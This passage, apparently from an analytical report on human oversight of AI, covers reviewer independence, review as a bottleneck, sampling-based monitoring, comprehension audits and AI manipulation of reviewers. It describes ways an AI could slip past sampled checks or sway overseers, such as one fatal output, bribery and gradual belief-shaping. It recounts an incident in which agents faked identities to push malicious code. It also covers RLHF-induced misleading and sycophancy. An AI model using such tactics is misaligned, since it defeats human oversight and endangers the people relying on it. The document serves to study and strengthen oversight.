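Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation prevents the shared errors that arise when one reviewer trusts another's check. It does less to prevent automation bias, because both people may have seen the same match from the same program.

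These duties don't apply yet. An amending law moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 may not apply to the drug company's system at all, because the Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research.

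Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind describe what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it. A company could give its reviewers a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias, and they might still approve nearly everything.

### Keeping reviewers independent and alert

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies but don't test them, and the evidence for individual measures varies. One of the simplest is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's or a colleague's. Barrett and colleagues recommend the same for reviewers of safety cases.

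This stops the first opinion from shaping the rest, and gives the company a record of how often people change their minds after seeing the AI's view. It works best when reviewers can form their own opinion. A toxicologist who doesn't understand a new molecule will write "uncertain" and then probably follow the AI critic. Even so, the board would learn more about how little its experts know from three answers of "uncertain" than from three approvals.

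Planted test cases can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The company slips molecules with known faults among the real ones and counts how many each reviewer catches. Someone who knows which molecules are planted has to ensure that nobody synthesizes them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a fault could take a break, change tasks or get more training. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results for other purposes.

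Planted faults can also show how independent the reviewers are. Suppose the company plants 100 over a year and each of three reviewers misses 20. About one fault should get past all three if their mistakes are independent, and about ten if they share the blind spot from the earlier example. The company can therefore find out which column of the table applies, at least for the kinds of fault it knows how to plant. Asking chemists from another company to design some of the faults would widen the range tested.

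Rotation moves people between tasks, or between work with AI and work without it. It should help with fatigue, since a reviewer who spends two days a week in the laboratory has less time to develop a habit of approving. It does not correct blind spots if every reviewer in the rotation has the same training. Frequent rotation can also mean that a newcomer reviews a molecule without knowing that a similar one failed two years ago.

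Accountability gives reviewers a reason to be careful. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving an answer, and that companies drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. A toxicologist whose bonus depends on the number of drugs entering trials is a poor choice for the release board. With several layers of review, the company also has to decide what each reviewer is responsible for. If three people sign the same form, each can assume that the others did the checking. It would be better to make one responsible for the drug's effects on the liver, another for its effects on the heart and a third for the synthesis route, with some overlap so that others have a chance to catch one person's mistake.

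Incentives can't give reviewers knowledge they lack. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, bonuses for correct answers did not remove confirmation bias. Harsh penalties for approving a bad molecule could also lead reviewers to reject all unfamiliar molecules, which are the reason the company built the system.

Practicing without AI is meant to help reviewers acquire and keep skills they would otherwise lack. Each month, for example, the toxicologists could assess several compounds without AI and compare their answers with laboratory results. Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports this kind of practice for people who are still learning. The Norwegian study suggests that experienced people may need it less, at least after using AI for a limited period. Practice can maintain today's standard of skill among toxicologists, but it can't bring them up to the level of a system that keeps improving.

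The company would also have to make sure that the practice was done without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did despite stricter warnings.

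## Human review as a bottleneck

Recording independent opinions, planting test cases and practising without AI can make reviewers more reliable but take up the reviewers' time. If the drug-design system can produce a molecule in minutes, the company's output soon depends on how fast its chemists and toxicologists can work.

### What an hour of review costs

Suppose a piece of work takes 9 hours to produce and 1 hour to review. An AI system that produces it 100 times faster cuts the 9 hours to 0.09, or about five minutes. The review still takes an hour, so the whole job takes 1.09 hours instead of 10, which is about 9.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast system couldn't make the whole job more than 10 times faster if the review still took an hour.

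If making the work takes *m* hours, reviewing it takes *r* hours, and AI makes it *k* times faster, then

speed-up = (*m* + *r*) / (*m*/*k* + *r*)

Human review limits how much a faster AI can speed up the whole process. This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. As AI improves, review takes up a larger share of the total time, so the temptation to skip it grows.

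| AI makes the work | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from skipping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| At human speed | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 2.1 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 0.09 hours | 12 times faster |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.009 hours | 0.009 hours | 112 times faster |

A company working at human speed would finish about 11% faster if it dropped review, which hardly seems worth the risk. With the fastest system in the table, dropping the same review would let it finish 112 times faster.

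These figures describe one piece of work waiting for one reviewer. A company can raise its total output by hiring more reviewers, but about 11 reviewers would have to work constantly to keep up with a system that finishes a piece every 0.09 hours, and about 111 to keep up with a system ten times as fast. There may also be few people qualified to review a superhuman system's molecules.

Review isn't always the slowest step. Suppose a drug takes ten years to get from the first request to the pharmacy, and the company's own reviews account for three months of that. Skipping them would save only 2.5% of the time, because human trials would still take years. The pressure to skip review is much stronger early on, when chemists are choosing which molecules to make. It is also strong in software, where a company can use an answer as soon as it has one.

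### Twice as many changes per reviewer

Software developers usually propose a change to a program as a pull request. Colleagues can comment on it before someone merges it into the program. If the change causes trouble, someone can revert it, which removes it from the program.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

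By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total had grown by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
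| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The record does not show how carefully reviewers read the pull requests they approved without comment.

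Pull requests that did get written comments from a person remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. He and his colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass human review rather than by speeding it up.

The study covered a single company, where conditions were unusually favourable because it had many new projects and no limit on its spending on AI tools. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the researchers can't say exactly how much of the growth it caused, though reviewers had more work either way. With stricter controls, the researchers estimate that AI raised a developer's output by about 1.5 times.

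### More code, about as many comments

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. The data covered 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

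In code changes that a person had reviewed, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its 2024 level for changes with visible signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Some of the rest probably involved AI too, because developers often leave no trace of it.

Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output grew to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35% of its earlier level. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different groups of people, but it suggests that reviewers may be spreading about the same amount of attention over far more code, much like the reviewers who kept commenting on three pull requests a month.

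The share of changes that people reviewed at all held up better. It stayed around 80% for changes without signs of AI use. For 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, mostly with automation, it fell from about 50% to below 30%. Part of that drop came from a shift in which projects were active. Among projects active throughout, the share was about 40%.

Other studies of pull requests disagree about how closely people review AI's work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source changes made by a person and an AI together were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from four of the five AI agents studied drew more comments on average than changes written by people, though they were merged faster. He and colleagues found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes than on comparable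 ones by the same developer. Reviewers can therefore give each AI-written change at least as much attention as before and still fall behind because there are so many changes.

Staff at the leading AI companies describe the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by Bodkin and colleagues: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These remarks by individuals don't show how common the practice is. Neither company publishes figures on how well its staff understand the code they approve.

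### What a flat revert rate leaves open

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at the software company, whereas one might expect it to rise if reviewers had begun to let more bad changes through. He and colleagues also found that developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging AI-written changes, but they opened more new features too, by nearly the same amount. The researchers take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

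That seems right, but it doesn't show that review still works. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it, so the revert rate depends on two things:

revert rate = share of changes with a serious fault × share of those faults that someone notices and reverts

The revert rate can stay the same while more faults go unnoticed. Suppose 4% of changes have a serious fault, and people notice and revert half of them. The revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and people notice only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with an unnoticed fault rises from 2% to 6%. Developers who read less of the code could plausibly become worse at noticing its faults, so the fault rate might well rise while people notice a smaller share of the faults.

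Reverts also miss faults that take a long time to appear and code that works today but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues had no data on outages or other incidents. A steady merge rate is even weaker evidence, because reviewers who approved everything would produce a high one.

The revert rate could also be flat because the AI programs that now review 84% of the changes catch most of what people used to catch. The company could test this by planting faults and counting how many its reviewers and programs find.

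A low rate of withdrawals would be even less reassuring to a drug company. A programmer can undo a bad change in minutes, but withdrawing a pill that causes cancer after ten years doesn't undo the harm, and for most of those ten years the record would look perfect.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves, defines two terms that help describe what happened at the software company. People have oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets.

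Oversight capacity is the oversight an organisation could provide with its experts, time and monitoring tools, which may be more than a process actually gets. A company can have plenty of capacity and not use it, because review costs money or managers are careless. Hiring ten more toxicologists raises a drug company's capacity, but it doesn't improve the oversight the company provides if the toxicologists' manager tells them to approve everything by Friday.

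The gap can widen even while people do more reviewing, if the amount of work to review grows faster. For every 100 pull requests that the software company handled in early 2025, it handled about 310 in April 2026. The number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245.

This calculation assumes that every change needs the same scrutiny, but Chan and colleagues point out that AI can increase or reduce the need for it. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes and so need less scrutiny, but it may also produce more work and speed up progress so much that each decision matters more, which increases the need.

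AI can also increase or reduce the supply of oversight. It can take over routine work, leaving people more time to review. AI agents keep detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which employees wouldn't accept. But people who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and a company that needs fewer researchers may employ fewer people who could review. Whether the gap grows depends partly on what a company does with the time it saves.

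Chan and colleagues suggest ways to measure the gap. A company could investigate each serious defect to find out who or what had reviewed it, how thoroughly, and how long the defect lasted. It could also direct an AI system to sabotage research and check whether its safeguards detect the sabotage. Investigating defects reveals a failure only after the damage is done, and only if someone finds the defect. A sabotage test can expose weak oversight earlier, but only for the kinds of sabotage the testers think of.

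### Will systems that act outcompete systems that advise?

A company that keeps human reviewers may lose to a competitor that doesn't. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern argues that this is likely. The essay compares AI systems that only supply information, leaving people to approve and carry out every action, with systems that act on their own.

The first part of the argument is economic. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision of a stock-trading program, faster software can at most double its speed. This would put it at a severe disadvantage against rivals that have removed the person. As AI improves, the gain from replacing the person grows, until it may be worth using a system that is much faster or cheaper but worse in other respects.

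People can also start to make the results worse. Gwern's example is a form of chess in which each player uses chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs but still helped by choosing among their suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

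Gwern also argues that systems that act will become more intelligent than systems that only answer questions, because they can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. A system that can act can always choose only to answer questions, so in principle it should never do worse. If a rival drug company let its system run a laboratory, the system could test a hundred molecules and learn from the results while the first company's board was still discussing one.

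This part of the argument concerns ability, not safety. A system that could limit itself to answering questions might not do so when its operators want it to. The advantage of systems that act is also less clear in size, since language models learn a great deal from predicting fixed text without acting. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of systems that act, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

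Drexler replies to this kind of argument in his 2019 report on AI services. He distinguishes three things people can do in a research process:

- participate, by taking steps in the work itself, which can slow it down;
- guide, by setting its aims and judging its results;
- monitor, by watching how it uses information and resources and what the resulting systems can do, so that they can step in if something looks dangerous.

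People can guide and monitor AI research from outside the main cycle of work, so the work doesn't have to wait for them. Drexler concludes that AI research can run at full speed while people keep the roles that matter for safety.

He makes this argument only about basic research on AI, such as finding better training methods. He sets aside applications that affect the world directly, because they raise different concerns and many will need extensive human involvement anyway. Drug design is one of those applications, so the argument doesn't show that human review could stop being a bottleneck at a drug company.

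Even for basic research, the argument assumes that the work stays separate from the world until someone builds an application. OpenAI was still testing the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the agents had been using an unauthorised message board for almost three days when the attack began. Monitoring from outside the cycle has to be fast enough to stop such an incident, and if the work has to wait for the monitors to look, monitoring causes a delay after all.

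Another of Drexler's arguments fits the drug company better. He agrees with Gwern that competition will lead people to hand fast, tactical decisions to AI, such as aiming a missile or trading shares. But he expects people to keep strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and speed matters less. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options, so they would gain little by giving up the choice. Drexler also thinks human oversight adds value in design work, because a design is meant to give people what they want. A release board deciding whether to give a new drug to patients is making a strategic decision, and it has time to spend a month on it.

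Drexler suggests that when time is short, a decision-maker could scan a list of presumably excellent options and quickly choose one by instinct. This would keep a person formally in charge, but it would not protect against a harmful option that looks excellent.

The software company's experience partly supports both writers. Its managers kept the strategic decision to double output but gave up more and more of the small decisions about which changes were good enough. A company can run well that way if no single small decision can do much harm. But confinement is supposed to work even when one answer could be disastrous, so a person has to check every answer that carries that risk.

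### Checking a sample

People can monitor work by reviewing only a sample of it. If they review a random 5% of the work in the earlier example, the average review time per piece falls from an hour to three minutes. The average total time per piece falls from the original 10 hours to 0.14 hours, a speed-up of about 71 times, compared with 9.2 times under full review.

Reviewing a random sample of outputs catches common flaws more reliably than rare ones. Suppose 60 outputs share a similar flaw, each has an independent 5% chance of being checked, and reviewers always recognise the flaw when they see it. The chance of missing all 60 is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%, so the reviewers find at least one about 95% of the time. If only one output has the flaw, they find it 5% of the time.

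| Share of outputs checked | Chance of finding at least one of 60 flaws | Chance of finding at least one of 10 flaws | Chance of finding a single flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 40% | 5% |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 89% | 20% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% |

Checking a sample of outputs is a good way to learn how a system usually behaves, but it doesn't reliably stop a single bad answer. To have a 95% chance of finding one fatal flaw, reviewers would have to check 95% of the outputs, which saves almost no work.

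Sampling also requires reviewers who can recognise the flaw. If they notice only one in five of the flawed outputs they examine, checking a 5% sample gives them a 45% chance of finding at least one of the 60. If the flaw depends on chemistry that nobody understands, even reviewing every output would not reveal it.

It also matters when the company releases the outputs. If it holds back the whole batch until it has checked the sample, finding one flaw can stop the other 59 from getting out. If it releases outputs as it goes, an average of 19 flawed ones will get out before the reviewers see one.

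A system that wanted to cause harm would do better with one fatal output than with 60, because a single output would have a 95% chance of success. The threat of permanent shutdown might deter the system if it valued its future work, but a company that relied on that threat would again be relying on the system's goals. The sample also has to be unpredictable, because a system that knew which outputs people would read could behave well only in those.

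The company can combine full review with sampling. The board could review every molecule before anyone makes it, while chemists check 5% of the system's routine predictions about how compounds dissolve. He and colleagues recommend a similar approach for software, in which a company decides in advance which changes may go in without human review and keeps track of the code that people no longer read. This works as long as the company can tell which outputs are routine, but a wrong prediction about how a compound dissolves could matter a great deal if someone later used it to set a dose.

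### Comprehension audits

A company can also check the reviewers' understanding. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to find out whether they understand it. They designed the audits for leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code.

The auditors work inside the company for months and choose what to examine, which might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. They question the people who directed the work and accepted its results, even if AI did nearly all of it. The team gets little notice, so it can't learn the material just for the audit. The questioning lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam. Team members may use software to find and display their work, but they can't use AI to analyse it or answer for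 them.

The team has to explain how the work is designed, how it behaves and fails, and why they made the main decisions. They also have to know the results and any anomalies. At least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important point. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the whole industry lacks that understanding.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the team stops developing that piece of work, and the company can't release any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a department can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The company must not punish individuals for a failure, since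 people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they didn't know.

Random audits mainly serve to detect a general loss of understanding. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5% of it, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit. A company therefore can't audit everything, and audits will usually miss a single badly understood piece of work.

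Nobody has tried comprehension audits at an AI company yet. Bodkin and colleagues note that if a trial found no failures, either staff understood their work or the audits might have been too weak to show that they didn't. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access may hesitate to fail it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

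An audit also doesn't test whether the work is right. Under the proposed rules, a team that understands its work passes even if it has made a mistake in its scientific judgement. The audits might still make reviewers more careful, because people who know they may have to explain a decision tend to check it more thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment that found this effect.

Audits don't remove the bottleneck either, because people still need time to understand the work before they approve it. They penalise companies that bypass this review. If only one company adopts audits, its rivals gain the speed advantage that Gwern describes, which is one reason Bodkin and colleagues want governments to eventually require them.

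The drug company could use a similar audit to question its release board about a molecule the board has approved. The chemists could probably explain the synthesis route. But if the molecule is beyond human chemistry, nobody could explain why it doesn't harm the liver, and the board would fail. The company could excuse the board from explaining biology that no one understands, much as Bodkin and colleagues excuse AI researchers from explaining their models, but then the board could pass without knowing whether the molecule is poisonous.

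## Reviewers as a channel for manipulation

When the release board approves a molecule that nobody can explain, it relies on whatever made the molecule seem safe, and much of that comes from the system that designed it. If the system can change the reviewers' minds, it can affect the world outside its compartment even without a network connection, robot or money, because the company acts on what the reviewers decide.

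### Four routes through the reviewers

The most obvious approach is to persuade a reviewer to loosen the limits. The drug-design system might argue that it could predict liver damage far better with the company's patient records or an hour of internet access. The argument could be true, which would make it harder to refuse. But the company lets the system send reviewers only a formula and a synthesis route, so it has no means of making the argument.

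A narrow channel gives less protection against a harmful answer that looks good. The system could choose a poisonous molecule that resembles well-known safe drugs, and it wouldn't have to argue for it in writing.

The system could also change what reviewers believe through many harmless answers. For example, it might propose 200 good drugs over three years that all contain the same unusual chemical group. The chemists might come to think of the group as safe and look less closely when it appears in a molecule where it is unsafe. They would still have been right to approve each of the 200 drugs. Restarting the system from a saved copy after each answer, as Drexler suggests, stops it from keeping track of a plan, but identical copies can all favour the same group without remembering anything.

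Dependence on the system could weaken review without any persuasion. If the company closes its own discovery laboratory and most of the drugs in its trials come from the system, refusing the system's answers could put the company out of business, so the board might approve a molecule it has doubts about. Managers could create this dependence unintentionally, just by trying to save money.

A reviewer has some chance of spotting a plea for internet access or a disguised poison in a single answer. A slow change in beliefs is visible only across many answers. Dependence on the AI is visible in the company's accounts, but toxicologists reviewing the answers don't normally read those.

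### Social engineering and dependence

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into breaking their own security rules. In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider how an oracle might use it to gain more control, for example by pretending to be benevolent, blackmailing or bribing people, or giving answers that subtly change the world until people release the oracle.

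Confining a system to a narrow domain makes some kinds of manipulation harder than others. Blackmail requires a secret about a particular person, so a system that doesn't know who its reviewers are would struggle to blackmail them. Bribery is easier. A system that designs drugs could offer a cure for a common fatal disease, which some of the reviewers' relatives would probably have, and claim that it needs slightly more freedom to finish the work.

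*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper by Armstrong, adds that people might become dependent on an oracle. Armstrong still considers oracles strictly safer than general AI systems, and holds that people can add many more layers of precaution. The precautions in the 2012 paper begin with physical isolation and limits on how people interact with the oracle. The paper also calls for more research on the guards, to find out which people are easiest to persuade and which features of a conversation lead them to release the oracle.

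Those precautions do little to reduce a company's dependence on the system. The company could keep some of its own chemists designing drugs, or switch the system off for a month each year. Either would cost money, but the company would learn how much refusing would hurt before it had to do so.

### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether an AI could talk its way out of a box by playing the AI himself. The gatekeeper, the other player, doubted that any AI could persuade them to release it. The two talked by text for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay if he failed. He lists two games, one against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and one against David McFadzean in July for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out.

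A player's account of a later game, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, summarises the rules. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count. The AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper can't walk away before the two hours are up.

Yudkowsky has never revealed how he won. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he didn't want people to read the conversations and decide they would have resisted. The secrecy has left plenty of room for doubt. One sceptic whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Shut up and do the impossible* thought he could have typed "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages.

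Yudkowsky played three more games after people offered him much larger stakes. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose, according to the encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment*. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%.

Other people's results are mixed too. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins, while *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* reports a loss. Players decide whether to publish, and a surprising win makes a better story than an uneventful loss, so the published games may overstate how often the AI player wins.

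If the reports are honest, the games show that some people who feel sure they could never be persuaded are wrong, but not how often a release board would give in. A gatekeeper has to decide alone, in a conversation they can't leave, whereas board members can take time over a proposal and ask colleagues about it. On the other hand, humans played the AI in these games, and a superintelligent AI might be more persuasive.

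Hobbyists have also replayed the AI-box game with language models. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest controlled experiment, although the researchers didn't design it as one of these games. In it, 120 people made four decisions with help from an AI adviser: whom to hire, where to invest, which business strategy to present, and how much of their computer a coding assistant could use. In two of the four, the adviser secretly pushed for a bad choice. The hostile coding assistant pushed for permission to read and change everything in the person's home folder, which resembles letting an AI out of its box on a small scale.

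Across the four decisions, people made the choice hostile advisers wanted 65.4% of the time. Some might have made it anyway, and the participants had no particular reason to think the adviser was working against them. A second AI program that warned people about manipulation reduced the figure to 30.4%.

### How persuasive current systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

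In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI system or a person. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included people who had done well in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours, and the best persuaders won up to £1,000.

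| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

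In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. That is encouraging for a company that wants a narrow channel, but the restricted AI still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points with a handful of short messages, about 70% of its unrestricted effect.

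False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when a larger share of their partner's claims were false.

Most of the AI's effect wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A release board could wait before it decides, though nobody knows how much of the effect fades within a few weeks, and waiting would not undo an approval the board has already given. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, the most important question for a system that answers the same reviewers for years.

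### From the public to trained reviewers

A toxicologist judging a molecule should be harder to persuade than a member of the public discussing a policy. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, and nobody had to defend their new opinion afterwards. Reviewers have data, colleagues and time, and they know that the system may be trying to mislead them.

Expertise may make reviewers harder to persuade, but it is unclear by how much. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the policy and 7.0 points among people who knew less. Because these figures are relative to human persuaders, they don't show how far expertise protects people from persuasion in general. Knowing that a message comes from an AI may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less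 persuasive.

A toxicologist reviewing a molecule beyond human chemistry has little knowledge to check the system's claims against, whereas someone discussing a British policy can draw on their own experience. The experiments also used models from 2025 and 2026, which are far from superintelligent. Participants didn't know whether their partner was an AI system, and the cash prizes went to the persuaders. The results therefore don't show how well a reviewer would resist persuasion if they had been warned and had good reason to, and a release board can't take an error rate from them.

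### The maintainer who refused

One reviewer faced a real manipulation attempt in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 122 runs, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

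In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, apparently because it wrongly connected the project with its task. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

A member of the public who grew suspicious of the code helped the maintainer by running it on an isolated machine and warning others about it. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a blog post that quotes AISI's technical paper, shows that the agent then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. A reviewer who counted opinions would have seen one against the code and one in favour.

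AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The agents had no instructions for or against deceiving anyone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI can't say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Scientific American reports that AISI declined its interview requests, and an outside review by METR was still being planned when AISI published its account.

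The case shows that a careful reviewer can resist a current system that lies persistently, though AISI concludes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people staying alert. The refusal was possible because someone could test the code safely and see what it did. The drug company's board has no equivalent test for a molecule that nobody has made.

### Manipulation without intent

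A system can learn to mislead its reviewers with no goal beyond a good score. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the model until its answers score highly with that program. The training rewards whatever people approve of, including wrong answers that look right.

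Some simple arithmetic shows when this becomes a problem. If *q* is the share of a system's answers that are good, *a* is the chance that a reviewer approves a good one, and *b* is the chance that they approve a bad one, then

approval rate = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

The reward for honest improvement shrinks as reviewers lose the ability to tell good work from bad. Suppose half of a system's molecules are good, and toxicologists who can judge them fairly well approve 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. Raising the share of good molecules by 10 percentage points would add 6 points to the approval rate, and making the bad molecules 10 points more likely to pass would add 5. If the molecules became so advanced that the toxicologists approved 70% of the bad ones, the same increase in good molecules would add only 2 points, while making the bad ones 10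 points more likely to pass would still add 5.

In the best-known experiment on this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results. The judges had 3 minutes for each story question and 10 for each program. Training raised the share of answers that people approved but barely raised the share that were correct. When answers were wrong both before and after training, the share that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the stories and 18.3 for the programs.

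Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, have since found serious problems with the set-up. The training program cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, for more than 85% of the questions the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The program that scored the answers wasn't given the stories. Under these conditions a model can't learn to answer correctly, so it learns to give answers that sound correct.

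When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared. They repeated only one of the three versions of the experiment and did not use human judges. They also accept that training on human approval gives a model some incentive to mislead.

An online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes Wen's reply that hiding the stories from the scoring program was realistic, because people with little time can't check an answer against a long document. This is not a very convincing description of how companies ordinarily train models. It fits the drug company better, because its reviewers may be unable to check an answer however much time they have.

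Other evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how this happens. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the scoring program learns to give agreement higher scores, and training a model against that program can strengthen the bias. The paper also proposes a correction that stops training from making the model more sycophantic.

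People tend to rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's rating data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But earlier studies disagree about whether models are already sycophantic before they are trained on such ratings, so people's approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy.

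In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Users could see the flattery, but it would be harder to notice that a drug-design AI had learned which molecules toxicologists like, because its answers would look like good work.

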